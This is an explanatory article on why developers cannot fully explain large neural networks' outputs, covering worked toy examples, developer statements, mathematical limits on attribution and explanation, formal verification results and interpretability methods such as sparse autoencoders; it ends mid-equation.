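# Why the developers of large neural networks cannot fully explain their outputs, and what this means for supervising deployed systems

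## How networks are trained, and what explaining an output would mean

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications and additions. It might turn the pixels of a camera image into a steering angle, or the words of a question, coded as numbers, into the next word of a reply. Programmers write the code that arranges this arithmetic, but they do not choose the multipliers, which are called *parameters* or *weights*. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers until the outputs are mostly right.

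Large neural networks write software, read medical scans and drive cars, but the companies that make them usually cannot fully explain why a network produced a particular output, even though they have the code, the training data and every number inside the model. This is called *opacity*, which means that people cannot trace a system's outputs to reasons they can understand, even with full access to it.

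### A network small enough to compute by hand

Take a toy network that controls a vehicle's brake. It has two inputs: closeness, which runs from 0 (nothing in range) to 1 (touching), and speed, which runs from 0 (stationary) to 1 (top speed). Between the inputs and the output sit two *hidden units*, A and B, each of which mixes the inputs in its own proportions:

- A = max(0, 2 × closeness + 1 × speed − 1)
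- B = max(0, −1 × closeness + 2 × speed − 0.5)
- score = 1.5 × A − 1 × B − 0.2

The "max" turns any negative result into zero. The vehicle brakes if the score is above zero. The network has nine parameters: six weights that each multiply a value and three constants that shift the result.

Suppose closeness is 0.6 and speed is 0.8. Then A is 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.0, B is −0.6 + 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the vehicle brakes. The intermediate values 1.0 and 0.5 are the network's *activations* for this input.

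Two ways of testing whether speed was a reason for braking give opposite answers. Setting speed to zero lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1, which suggests that speed strongly favoured braking. Raising speed slightly, from 0.8 to 0.9, also lowers the score, from 0.8 to 0.75, which suggests that speed counted against braking. Both calculations are correct, because speed raises the score through A and lowers it through B, and at this distance B stays at zero until speed passes 0.55. With only nine numbers in the network, a little algebra is enough to explain the conflict. It also reveals a dangerous fault. At closeness 0.4, the vehicle brakes at half speed (score 0.15) but fails to brake at full speed (score −0.1).

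*Gradient descent*, rather than a human designer, sets a network's weights, or parameters. It starts with random parameters and runs the network on an example whose right answer is known. For each parameter, it calculates how much the error would change if that parameter moved a little. Together, these slopes are the gradient. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next example.

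The failed case illustrates one such step. Closeness is 0.4, speed is 1 and the right answer is "brake", so the score needs to go up. The score's slope is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 with respect to A's weight on closeness and 1.5 with respect to A's weight on speed. Moving each parameter by 0.05 times its slope changes A's weight on closeness from 2 to 2.03 and its weight on speed from 1 to 1.075, and the other seven parameters shift too. The score on this example rises from −0.1 to about 0.39, and the vehicle now brakes. The step corrected this answer but left the strange tendency in place. When both hidden units are active, more speed still lowers the score, by 0.19 per unit of speed instead of 0.5. Nobody specified what A or B should stand for at any point, and the procedure keeps no record of a reason.

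### The same arithmetic at full size

Large language models are trained the same way, on text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how researchers start with random parameters and have the model predict the next word, while a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each attempt, trillions of times. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the model described in *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The company then trained the model further through trial and error in real and simulated environments.

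Its successor, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion parameters. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, compared with the toy network's one layer of hidden units. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. A routing step picks 16 of 896 blocks, leaving 104 billion parameters active. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses an earlier model of the same type to explain that the amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters, while memory use depends on the total.

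The toy network needed six multiplications and six additions for its six weights. A large model also needs roughly two operations per active parameter, so Kimi K3 performs about 208 billion operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation a second would need about 6,600 years to do the same, and a reply runs to hundreds of tokens.

Researchers can read every parameter in a network and record every activation. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron. Yet these measurements do not explain the network's outputs, and no one can use them to predict its response to a new prompt.

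*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online companion to a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building superhuman AI, compares large neural networks with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was also full of numbers, but its engineers could have said what each one meant and roughly what would happen if they changed it, because they had put it there for a purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds does not want a lecture on quantum fields, even though the fields in a sense account for everything the differential does. Developers have something close to the quantum-field explanation of a network's output. They can replay exactly the computation that produced it, but they cannot say what the parts of that computation are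 for.

### Four requests in one word

Someone who wants the braking network "explained" could be after any of four things.

Someone who asks for an explanation of a model may want to know why it produced a particular output, such as why a vehicle braked at a given moment, or how it behaves in general, across all distances and speeds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces separate lines of research to these two requests. Work on single decisions produced methods for scoring inputs by their influence on the output. Work on how a network solves a whole class of problems grew into *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to identify the computations inside a trained network.

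People may also want to know how training produced the behavior. In the toy case, the training data might have held too few fast vehicles at middle distances. For a large model the question is much harder to answer, because the final parameters depend on the random starting values and the order of the examples as well as on their content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that estimate how much particular training examples influenced an output.

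The remaining request is for a prediction of what the model will do next. Sharkey and colleagues set a high standard by defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

An answer to one of these requests may not help with another. Someone could know exactly why the vehicle braked at closeness 0.6 and still not know that it will fail to brake at 0.4. A test driver with a log of ten thousand runs could predict that failure without knowing about hidden unit B. People near the vehicle mainly need to know what it will do, and an explanation of a single past output is weak evidence for that.

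Many of the explanations on offer for large models are *post-hoc explanations*: a method or model that had no part in the original computation produces them after the fact. A common type is *feature attribution*, which gives each part of the input a score for its share in the output. Both calculations about speed were attributions of this sort. One removed the input and the other nudged it, and they came out with opposite signs on a network of nine parameters. (For larger networks, mathematicians have proved limits on what such scores can deliver.)

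*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output, and it has little to do with how convincing the explanation sounds. "The vehicle braked because the object was close and the vehicle was going fast" would satisfy most people, but it is half true at best, because at that point any extra speed pushed the output away from braking.

### Which kinds of opacity remain for the developer

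People who call AI a black box can mean different things. In 2016 the Berkeley researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the observer's lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how a learning algorithm computes and how people reason.

Secrecy hinders outsiders who want to explain a model's outputs, but not the model's developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some models remove this obstacle for everyone. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters whose weights, training configurations, data mixtures and training code have been released. Anyone with the hardware can recompute that model's outputs number by number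 but, like its developers, still cannot fully explain them.

Lack of skill does not apply to developers in any simple way either, although large projects divide the work and no single engineer knows every part. The remaining explanation is the mismatch. Gradient descent favors whatever combination of weights lowers the error, whether or not a person could put it into words. Unit B in the toy network is a mild case because it can still be described: it responds to "fast and not too close" and counts against braking.

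The philosophy of science has a more exact definition of opacity. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity that isn't essential can go away as people learn more. Humphreys was writing about simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

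Humphreys said that which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process, and remarked that a step in a mathematical proof may matter to one reader and be too trivial to mention for another. If every multiplication counts, the 6,600 years are enough to show that Kimi K3 is essentially opaque to everyone, including its developers. But by that standard a large company's payroll software is also opaque, and this troubles nobody, because a programmer can say what each part is for.

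*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) reaches a similar view by examining whether Humphreys's definition of opacity explains the complaints of working scientists. The definition fits some forms of machine learning but only partly explains the complaints, which also arise because researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models. This seems right, and it fits Beisbart's earlier proposal that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

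Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to the habit of attributing opacity to the observer's limitations, and holds that in some cases it does not arise from them at all. If large networks are among these cases, hiring better engineers would not help much.

Secrecy does not stop developers from explaining their own networks' outputs, and lack of skill mostly does not either. The remaining obstacle is the mismatch between a network's computation and what a person can understand. A person will never be able to follow every operation, because there are too many. The lack of descriptions that a person could use is a gap in present knowledge, and it is unclear how much of that gap research can close.

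### What developers say themselves

Some people in the industry have denied this gap. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reports that Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. It also reports that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim to the US Senate, later conceded under questioning that it was untrue. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, expressed the usual view in 2024 when he said that "we don't understand how neural networks work."

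The best-known admission of this by the head of a company is in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be. A food delivery app lets a customer leave a tip because a programmer wrote that function. But when a language model summarizes a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose one word over another, or why it sometimes gets a fact wrong after getting many right. Amodei borrowed a phrase from a co-founder, Chris Olah, that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for training by choosing the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm.

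Amodei still bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, and he gave Anthropic's own goal as reliably detecting "most model problems" by 2027. The essay also advocates more research and export controls on chips, and Amodei expected interpretability to bring the company a commercial advantage. These interests are a reason for some caution about his forecast, but less reason to doubt his admission, which researchers with other employers make just as flatly. Sharkey and colleagues, who come from several companies, universities and nonprofits, wrote the same year that developers only need to design the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

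By autumn 2026 the models were far stronger, but the admissions had barely changed. In *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column published the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research contrasts these models with traditional software, where people can design specific behaviors: "Instead, you're sort of growing it." The column also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI becoming so capable. Altman's remark differs from the other admissions because it concerns AI's effects on the world, which would be uncertain even if developers knew what every weight did. VandeHei and Allen's summary, that the makers admit they can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it, is stronger than any of the statements they quote.

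In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues, most of them academics, write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." They use the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

One statement in the Axios column bears directly on Amodei's goal for 2027. It comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to the goals its developers intend. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that checking models for alignment problems "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as ones that draw on interpretability.

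## Mathematical limits on explanation

Research may yet explain much of what developers cannot explain today, but mathematicians have proved that no method can provide certain kinds of explanation. Several of these proofs rule out less than the titles of the papers suggest. Researchers can also sometimes prove what a network will do even when they cannot explain why.

### Four conditions that cannot all hold

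*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that a model and its explanation cannot meet four conditions at once: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful. Because interpretability is hard to define, Suzuki and Wang use one of its requirements instead, that the explanation be short enough to read. If every completely faithful explanation is too long to read, none of them is interpretable.

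In words, the model's log perplexity plus the length of the explanation is at least the complexity of the output, up to some smaller terms. In symbols, for an input x and an output y:

−log Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

- Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, and −log Q(y | x) is its *log perplexity*. A model that gives the right output a probability of 1/8 has a log perplexity of 3 bits. Better models have lower values.
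- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the most bits that any one character takes up (7 for plain English text). The explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can read it and calculate, to any precision, the probability that the model gives to every possible output for x.
- C(y | x) is the *conditional Kolmogorov complexity* of y, which is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A random string of the same length has high complexity.
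- c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the input or the output.

Suzuki and Wang then average both sides over the inputs and outputs that the model encounters. This shows that expected log perplexity plus expected explanation length must be at least the expected complexity of the output, up to logarithmic terms.

The proof turns the explanation into a program. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate Q, and a standard coding method then assigns each output a code about as long as its log perplexity. Together, the explanation and the code for y amount to a program that prints y, so their combined length must be at least that of the shortest such program.

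Suppose the right answer to a question has a complexity of 8,000 bits, and the model's log perplexity on it is 3,000 bits. The explanation has to supply the remaining 5,000 bits or so (the logarithmic term subtracts about 25). At 7 bits per character, this is roughly 710 characters, or a paragraph of about 120 words.

For a single answer, the bound never requires an explanation much longer than a paragraph, which is no great obstacle to understanding. An output's complexity cannot much exceed its length, because a program can contain the output and print it. The minimum length of an explanation is therefore never much greater than the length of the answer. If the answer is "yes", the minimum is a few bits at most, and the constant c, which is negative in Suzuki and Wang's proof, can remove this minimum entirely.

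The lower bound can also vanish for long answers. If an answer is complex because it is partly random, the model cannot predict the random part, and the log perplexity accounts for the complexity, so the explanation doesn't have to. Suzuki and Wang respond that this does not always happen. They construct an environment where the only right output is a fixed string of very high complexity. A model can do well there only by storing the string, so a complete explanation of the model must contain it too. This suggests that the bound matters most for models that store many arbitrary facts, as large language models do.

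The bound is stronger for explanations of a whole model. Suzuki and Wang note that such an explanation must be at least as long, up to a constant, as the longest one needed for any single input. Their definitions also allow a thousand questions to count as one input and their answers as one output. If each answer added 5,000 bits that could not be derived from the others, a complete explanation would need about 5 million bits, the length of a long novel. Suzuki and Wang add that a model's internal values can count as part of its output, so the bound also covers explanations of those values, which involve far more to account for.

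A long explanation can be easy to follow if it is regular, but a regular explanation can be shortened, as a million repetitions of "01" can. So where even the shortest explanation is long, no regular explanation exists.

Nobody can put real numbers into the inequality because, as Suzuki and Wang concede, the complexity term is practically impossible to compute. They argue that human language is complex in the required sense because programs wrote poorly until very large models came along. This argument is plausible, but it isn't based on a measurement of language's complexity.

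A model's own code and weights are always one completely faithful explanation of its outputs. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person who read English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, which is tiny by 2026 standards, holds 56 billion bits, which would take fourteen years to read at that rate.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete. That seems right, but their theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. They leave open how short an explanation could be if it had to be right about only 99% of a model's behavior, or only about the behavior that could injure someone.

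### Two sensors that always agree

Most explanations in use are partial. Feature attributions calculated by SHAP are among the most popular. SHAP is based on *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. In SHAP, the participants are the model's inputs, which are added one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change in the output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

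Suppose a vehicle has a left and a right distance sensor that always give the same reading. One model outputs the left reading, another the right reading, and a third the mean of the two. All three give identical outputs on all real data, so no test on such data can tell them apart.

Now both sensors read 1, and each model outputs 1. Calculating the credits requires choosing an input value for any sensor that has not joined yet. One option is the sensor's average reading, 0. In the left-only model, the output then goes from 0 to 1 when the left sensor joins, whatever the order, and the right sensor changes nothing, so the credits are (1, 0). In the right-only model they are (0, 1). In the averaging model each sensor adds 0.5 when it joins, so they are (0.5, 0.5).

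Another option is to infer the missing reading from the sensor that has joined. If the left sensor reads 1, the right one must as well, so whichever sensor joins first gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each sensor 0.5 in every model.

| Model | Credits if a missing sensor takes its average value | Credits if its value is inferred from the other sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Left sensor only | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
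| Right sensor only | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Mean of both | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Using the average value shows correctly which model would fail if the left sensor broke, but it requires running the models on a pair of readings, 1 and 0, that never occurs in the data. Inferring the value keeps the readings realistic, but it gives half the credit to a sensor that the model never uses. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two calculations agree only when the inputs are independent. They trace much of the measured disagreement between attribution methods to such choices.

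Retraining makes the problem worse, because a developer might get the left-only model one time and the right-only model the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are *collinear* (strongly correlated), no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of inputs, with no ties.

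The two-sensor example shows why. A complete ranking must put one sensor first, say the left. If the ranking is stable, it also puts the left sensor first for the model that uses only the right one, so it is not faithful to that model.

The argument assumes only that training can produce models that rank the two inputs in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every step. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often its assumption holds. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them.

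Most of this evidence comes from gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The input that the first tree picks tends to absorb the signal it shares with correlated inputs. When two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the theory predicts that the one picked first gets about 5.3 times as much credit as the other. Caraker and colleagues measured credit by counting how often each input appeared in the trees, and found a ratio of 2.0 for the simplest trees and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. They describe their formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. They also claim that the impossibility applies to neural networks if training makes one of the correlated inputs dominant, which the random starting weights can cause.

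They give the example of a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, two inputs that are usually correlated. If the lender retrains the model on the same data, the main reason it gives for refusing an applicant could switch from one input to the other.

Caraker and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up completeness. They train at least 25 models, average the attributions and report a tie where two inputs are interchangeable, which brings the rate of reversals below 1%. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to learn, so it may not explain why one particular model refused someone a loan. No company is likely to train a frontier language model 25 times to settle a ranking, either. The theorem is less limiting for a single deployed model, because a faithful and complete ranking of that model's inputs still exists, although it may change when the model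 is retrained.

### How little a score can reveal about behavior

A faithful ranking of one model's inputs may still be a poor guide to what the model will do. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for some baseline input, which is not what Caraker and colleagues mean by the word. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

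Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any such attribution method can fail to do better than random guessing when people use it to infer how a model behaves. They assume the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The result covers common uses of attributions, such as working out how the model responds to small changes in its input, checking whether it relies on irrelevant inputs, and advising someone on what to change to get a different decision.

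The braking network from earlier shows how this can happen. Closeness is fixed at 0.6, so only speed varies, and the baseline is a speed of zero. The braking score is 0.1 at speed zero and 0.8 at speed 0.8, so a complete method has to give speed a credit of +0.7. Speed would get the same credit in a different network whose score rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.8 over that range and then keeps rising. Yet increasing the speed slightly above 0.8 would raise the score in the straight-line network and lower it in the braking network, and someone who sees only the +0.7 cannot tell which network it came from.

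Later papers sometimes misdescribe this theorem. Caraker and colleagues summarize it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which cannot be right, because SHAP has both. The theorem shows only that attributions can mislead, not that they usually do. They can be very informative for a model that is close to linear.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once people have defined exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. For example, anyone who wants to know whether the vehicle would still brake at speed 0.9 can run the network with the speed input set to 0.9.

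### Proving behavior without explaining it

A network that takes continuous measurements has infinitely many possible inputs, so repeated runs cannot test them all. *Formal verification* is an attempt to prove that every input in some region produces an acceptable output.

This can be done by hand for the braking network. An example is the claim that the vehicle brakes whenever closeness is at least 0.5 and speed is at least 0.2. Each hidden unit is either active (above zero) or inactive (at zero), and for any combination of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a linear formula.

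Unit A is always active in this region because 2 × closeness + speed − 1 is at least 0.2, so only unit B needs two cases. If B is inactive, the score is 1.5 × A − 0.2, which is at least 0.1. If B is active, the score is 4 × closeness − 0.5 × speed − 1.2, which is at least 0.3. The score is above zero in both cases, so the vehicle brakes at every point in the region, and the proof does not depend on what A or B stands for.

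Units like A and B, which turn negative values into zero, are called *ReLUs*, and many modern networks use them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has any input that violates a given property is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, in this case by running the network on the proposed input. But nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and a quick method for one NP-complete problem would give a quick method for all of them.

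The proof rewrites a well-known logic puzzle, called 3-SAT, as a neural network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "P or Q or not R", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters satisfies every clause. Code true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not R" becomes 1 − R. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause:

clause = 1 − max(0, 1 − (P + Q + (1 − R)))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three terms is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these results, so its output reaches n only if all n clauses are true. Some extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A tool that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore also decide quickly whether any set of such clauses can all be true at once.

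Verifying a network by checking every combination of active and inactive units, as in the braking example, is impractical for all but very small networks. Two units have only four combinations, but 300 units have 2 to the power 300, or about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved useful facts about networks of this size, with 300 ReLUs each. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored the correct advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 networks could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of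 conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Engineers had certified earlier versions partly by simulating 1.5 million encounters, but this could not rule out bad advice between the cases they tried.

Katz and colleagues' method avoids most of the 2^300 combinations in the same way that the braking proof avoided two of its four. It calculates limits on each unit's value, which often show that the unit can only be active, or only inactive, in the region being checked. Katz and colleagues often had to consider both cases for only about 10% of the units.

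"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports tests of ten properties on neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Six were proved for every network tested. One of the six is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Proving this for all 42 networks tested took about three and a half hours in total. Another property took about 110 hours and was proved for 41 of 45 networks, while the attempts on the other four ran out of time. For one property, the attempt timed out on the only network tested.

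Katz and colleagues also found failures. In one network, the advice for one input was inconsistent with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks, which tended to repeat their previous advice, but the researchers decided that this behavior was acceptable. The error there was in the property, and a proof's usefulness depends on which property people choose to prove.

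These results have limits that matter for safety. The tool used rounded arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues acknowledged does not strictly guarantee a correct answer. They also proved facts only about the advice, and did not prove that aircraft following it will not collide.

Verification tools have improved a lot since 2017, and an annual competition tracks their progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are now among the smaller networks tested. The original runs took from seconds to days, but the organizers now allow 116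 seconds per property.

The 2026 problems include image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The largest network has 138 million, but the properties for it concern only whether small changes to an image's pixels can change the label. The problem set for that network dates from 2022, so the upper limit on size was probably about the same in 2025. These figures are the sizes of the networks the teams attempted, and the tools did not necessarily settle every case.

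Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are especially difficult to verify. One problem set in the 2026 competition consists of two transformers that classify images. Because of this difficulty, its proposers cut them down to two or three layers, leaving them with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Another set, whose networks have 500,000 to 68 million parameters, includes some transformers, but these take only five numbers as input. The language model Kimi K3 is more than 30 million times the size of either image classifier.

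Besides size, another obstacle is stating requirements mathematically. "Never advise clear of conflict when an aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as inequalities between numbers, but nobody knows how to do this for "never give harmful medical advice". One problem set in the competition shows how far researchers have got with language. A language model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes, for example to help a chatbot disclose that it is not human when a user asks. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in a box drawn around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The proof covers only the classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers.

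Tools for verifying neural networks can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems that uses the link between 3-SAT and ReLU networks to catch them. Its designer generated 3-SAT puzzles with known answers and encoded them as networks, so any wrong answer from a tool exposes a bug. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one.

For now, formal verification works for small networks with precisely stated requirements, so it is more useful for checking a small controller that limits what a large model can do than for checking the large model itself.

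### Partial explanations and average cases

None of these theorems rules out a short explanation that is exactly right about part of a model's behavior. For example, the rule "The vehicle brakes whenever closeness is at least 0.5 and speed is at least 0.2" is short and has no exceptions. Suzuki and Wang's bound does not apply to it because it omits the braking scores and the model's behavior outside that region. For people near the vehicle, such a rule may be more useful than a complete account of the network.

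The hardness result for verification also describes the worst case. An NP-complete problem can still be manageable for most of the instances people care about, as verification was for the aircraft networks.

Some researchers think that average behavior is the right thing to study. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is already emerging, and they call it "learning mechanics". Their evidence is of five kinds:

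- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom.
- Letting a network's width or depth grow towards infinity makes its behavior simpler to analyze.
- Simple laws describe some large-scale quantities, such as how performance improves with scale.
- Theorists can account for some of the settings that developers otherwise tune by trial and error.
- Very different networks often turn out to behave and represent information in similar ways.

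Simon and colleagues say that the main obstacle is complexity, and that nothing about the training process is hidden. They do not aim for complete explanations, and compare a theory that described everything to a map as large as the world.

Their forecast is more confident than the state of the field might suggest. They admit that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice. But they have some grounds for optimism, since engineers also built steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics.

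Even if the forecast is right, the theory may not explain a particular accident. It is meant to predict averages and other aggregate statistics accurately. It might predict that a driving model will make one serious error in ten million decisions, but not which decision or why. Simon and colleagues leave this finer detail largely to mechanistic interpretability, which they hope will be the biology of deep learning, with their own theory as its physics.

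## What researchers find inside trained networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply the detail that a theory of averages leaves out. The obvious starting point is a network's *neurons*, the units like A and B in the braking network. A researcher runs the network on thousands of inputs, records how strongly one neuron activates on each, and looks for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common.

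Some neurons have a clear function. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in the mid-2010s found edge detectors in the early layers of an image network, and neurons in text networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Other neurons fit no single description. A famous one in an image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and by 2023 many had given up on individual neurons as a starting point for analysis. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

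### Five concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. A network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons, and each neuron is part of many patterns.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. In the version below, the five patterns are evenly spaced around a circle.

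| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Eye | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Key | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The next layer can compute a score for each concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's row and adding the results. If only "dog" is present, the activations are (1, 0). "Dog" then scores 1, "apple" and "key" score 0.31, and the other two score below zero. But if "dog" and "heart" are present together, their patterns add up to (0.19, 0.59). "Dog" and "heart" now score only 0.19 each, while "apple" has the highest score, 0.62, even though it isn't present.

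Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once, which is true of most text. Astral Codex Ten describes an Anthropic experiment in which a tiny network had to store 400 features with 30 neurons, and so needed something like superposition. Such experiments show that networks can use superposition when they have fewer neurons than features, but by late 2026 researchers were again debating how much large models rely on it.

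### Unmixing the activations

If superposition is right, someone who wants to read a model's activations first has to unmix them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train for this purpose. It turns the list of activations x into a much longer list of *features* f, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

- f = max(0, E × x + b)
- x̂ = D × f + d
- loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

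E and D are tables of weights, b and d are constants, and gradient descent sets all four. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the copy, x̂. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, and researchers choose λ to set how much this penalty counts. A higher λ leaves fewer features active on each input, which makes the result easier to read but the copy less accurate.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has learned the five patterns in the table as its features, and λ is 0.1. For the activations (1, 0), it could use "dog" at strength 1, for a loss of 0.1. It could also use "apple" and "key" at about 1.62 each, which add up to the same activations but give a loss of 0.32. The penalty correctly favors "dog", but it also makes the strength slightly too low, because "dog" at 0.95 gives a loss of 0.0975, compared with 0.1 for an exact copy.

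For the mixture of "dog" and "heart", though, the penalty is lower for the wrong answer. Reporting both at full strength gives a penalty of 0.2, while reporting "apple" at 0.62 produces the same activations with a penalty of only 0.06. Such collisions are much less likely in a real model, which has thousands of neurons in each layer. But the loss is lower for shorter descriptions of the activations, and no part of it depends on how the model later uses them.

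Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model in October 2023, and by May 2024 had extracted many readable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. Some appeared relevant to safety. The features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate each one most strongly and writes a label for it.

### Tracing a single output

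A list of active features describes a model's state at one point in the computation, but not how one state leads to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's method for following the steps between states.

A language model's layers combine two kinds of calculation. *Attention* moves information from one position in the text to another, and *MLP blocks*, which contain the neurons, process the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the block outputs at that layer and all later ones. Its loss again has two parts:

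loss = Σ |y − ŷ|² + λ × Σ tanh(c × w × a)

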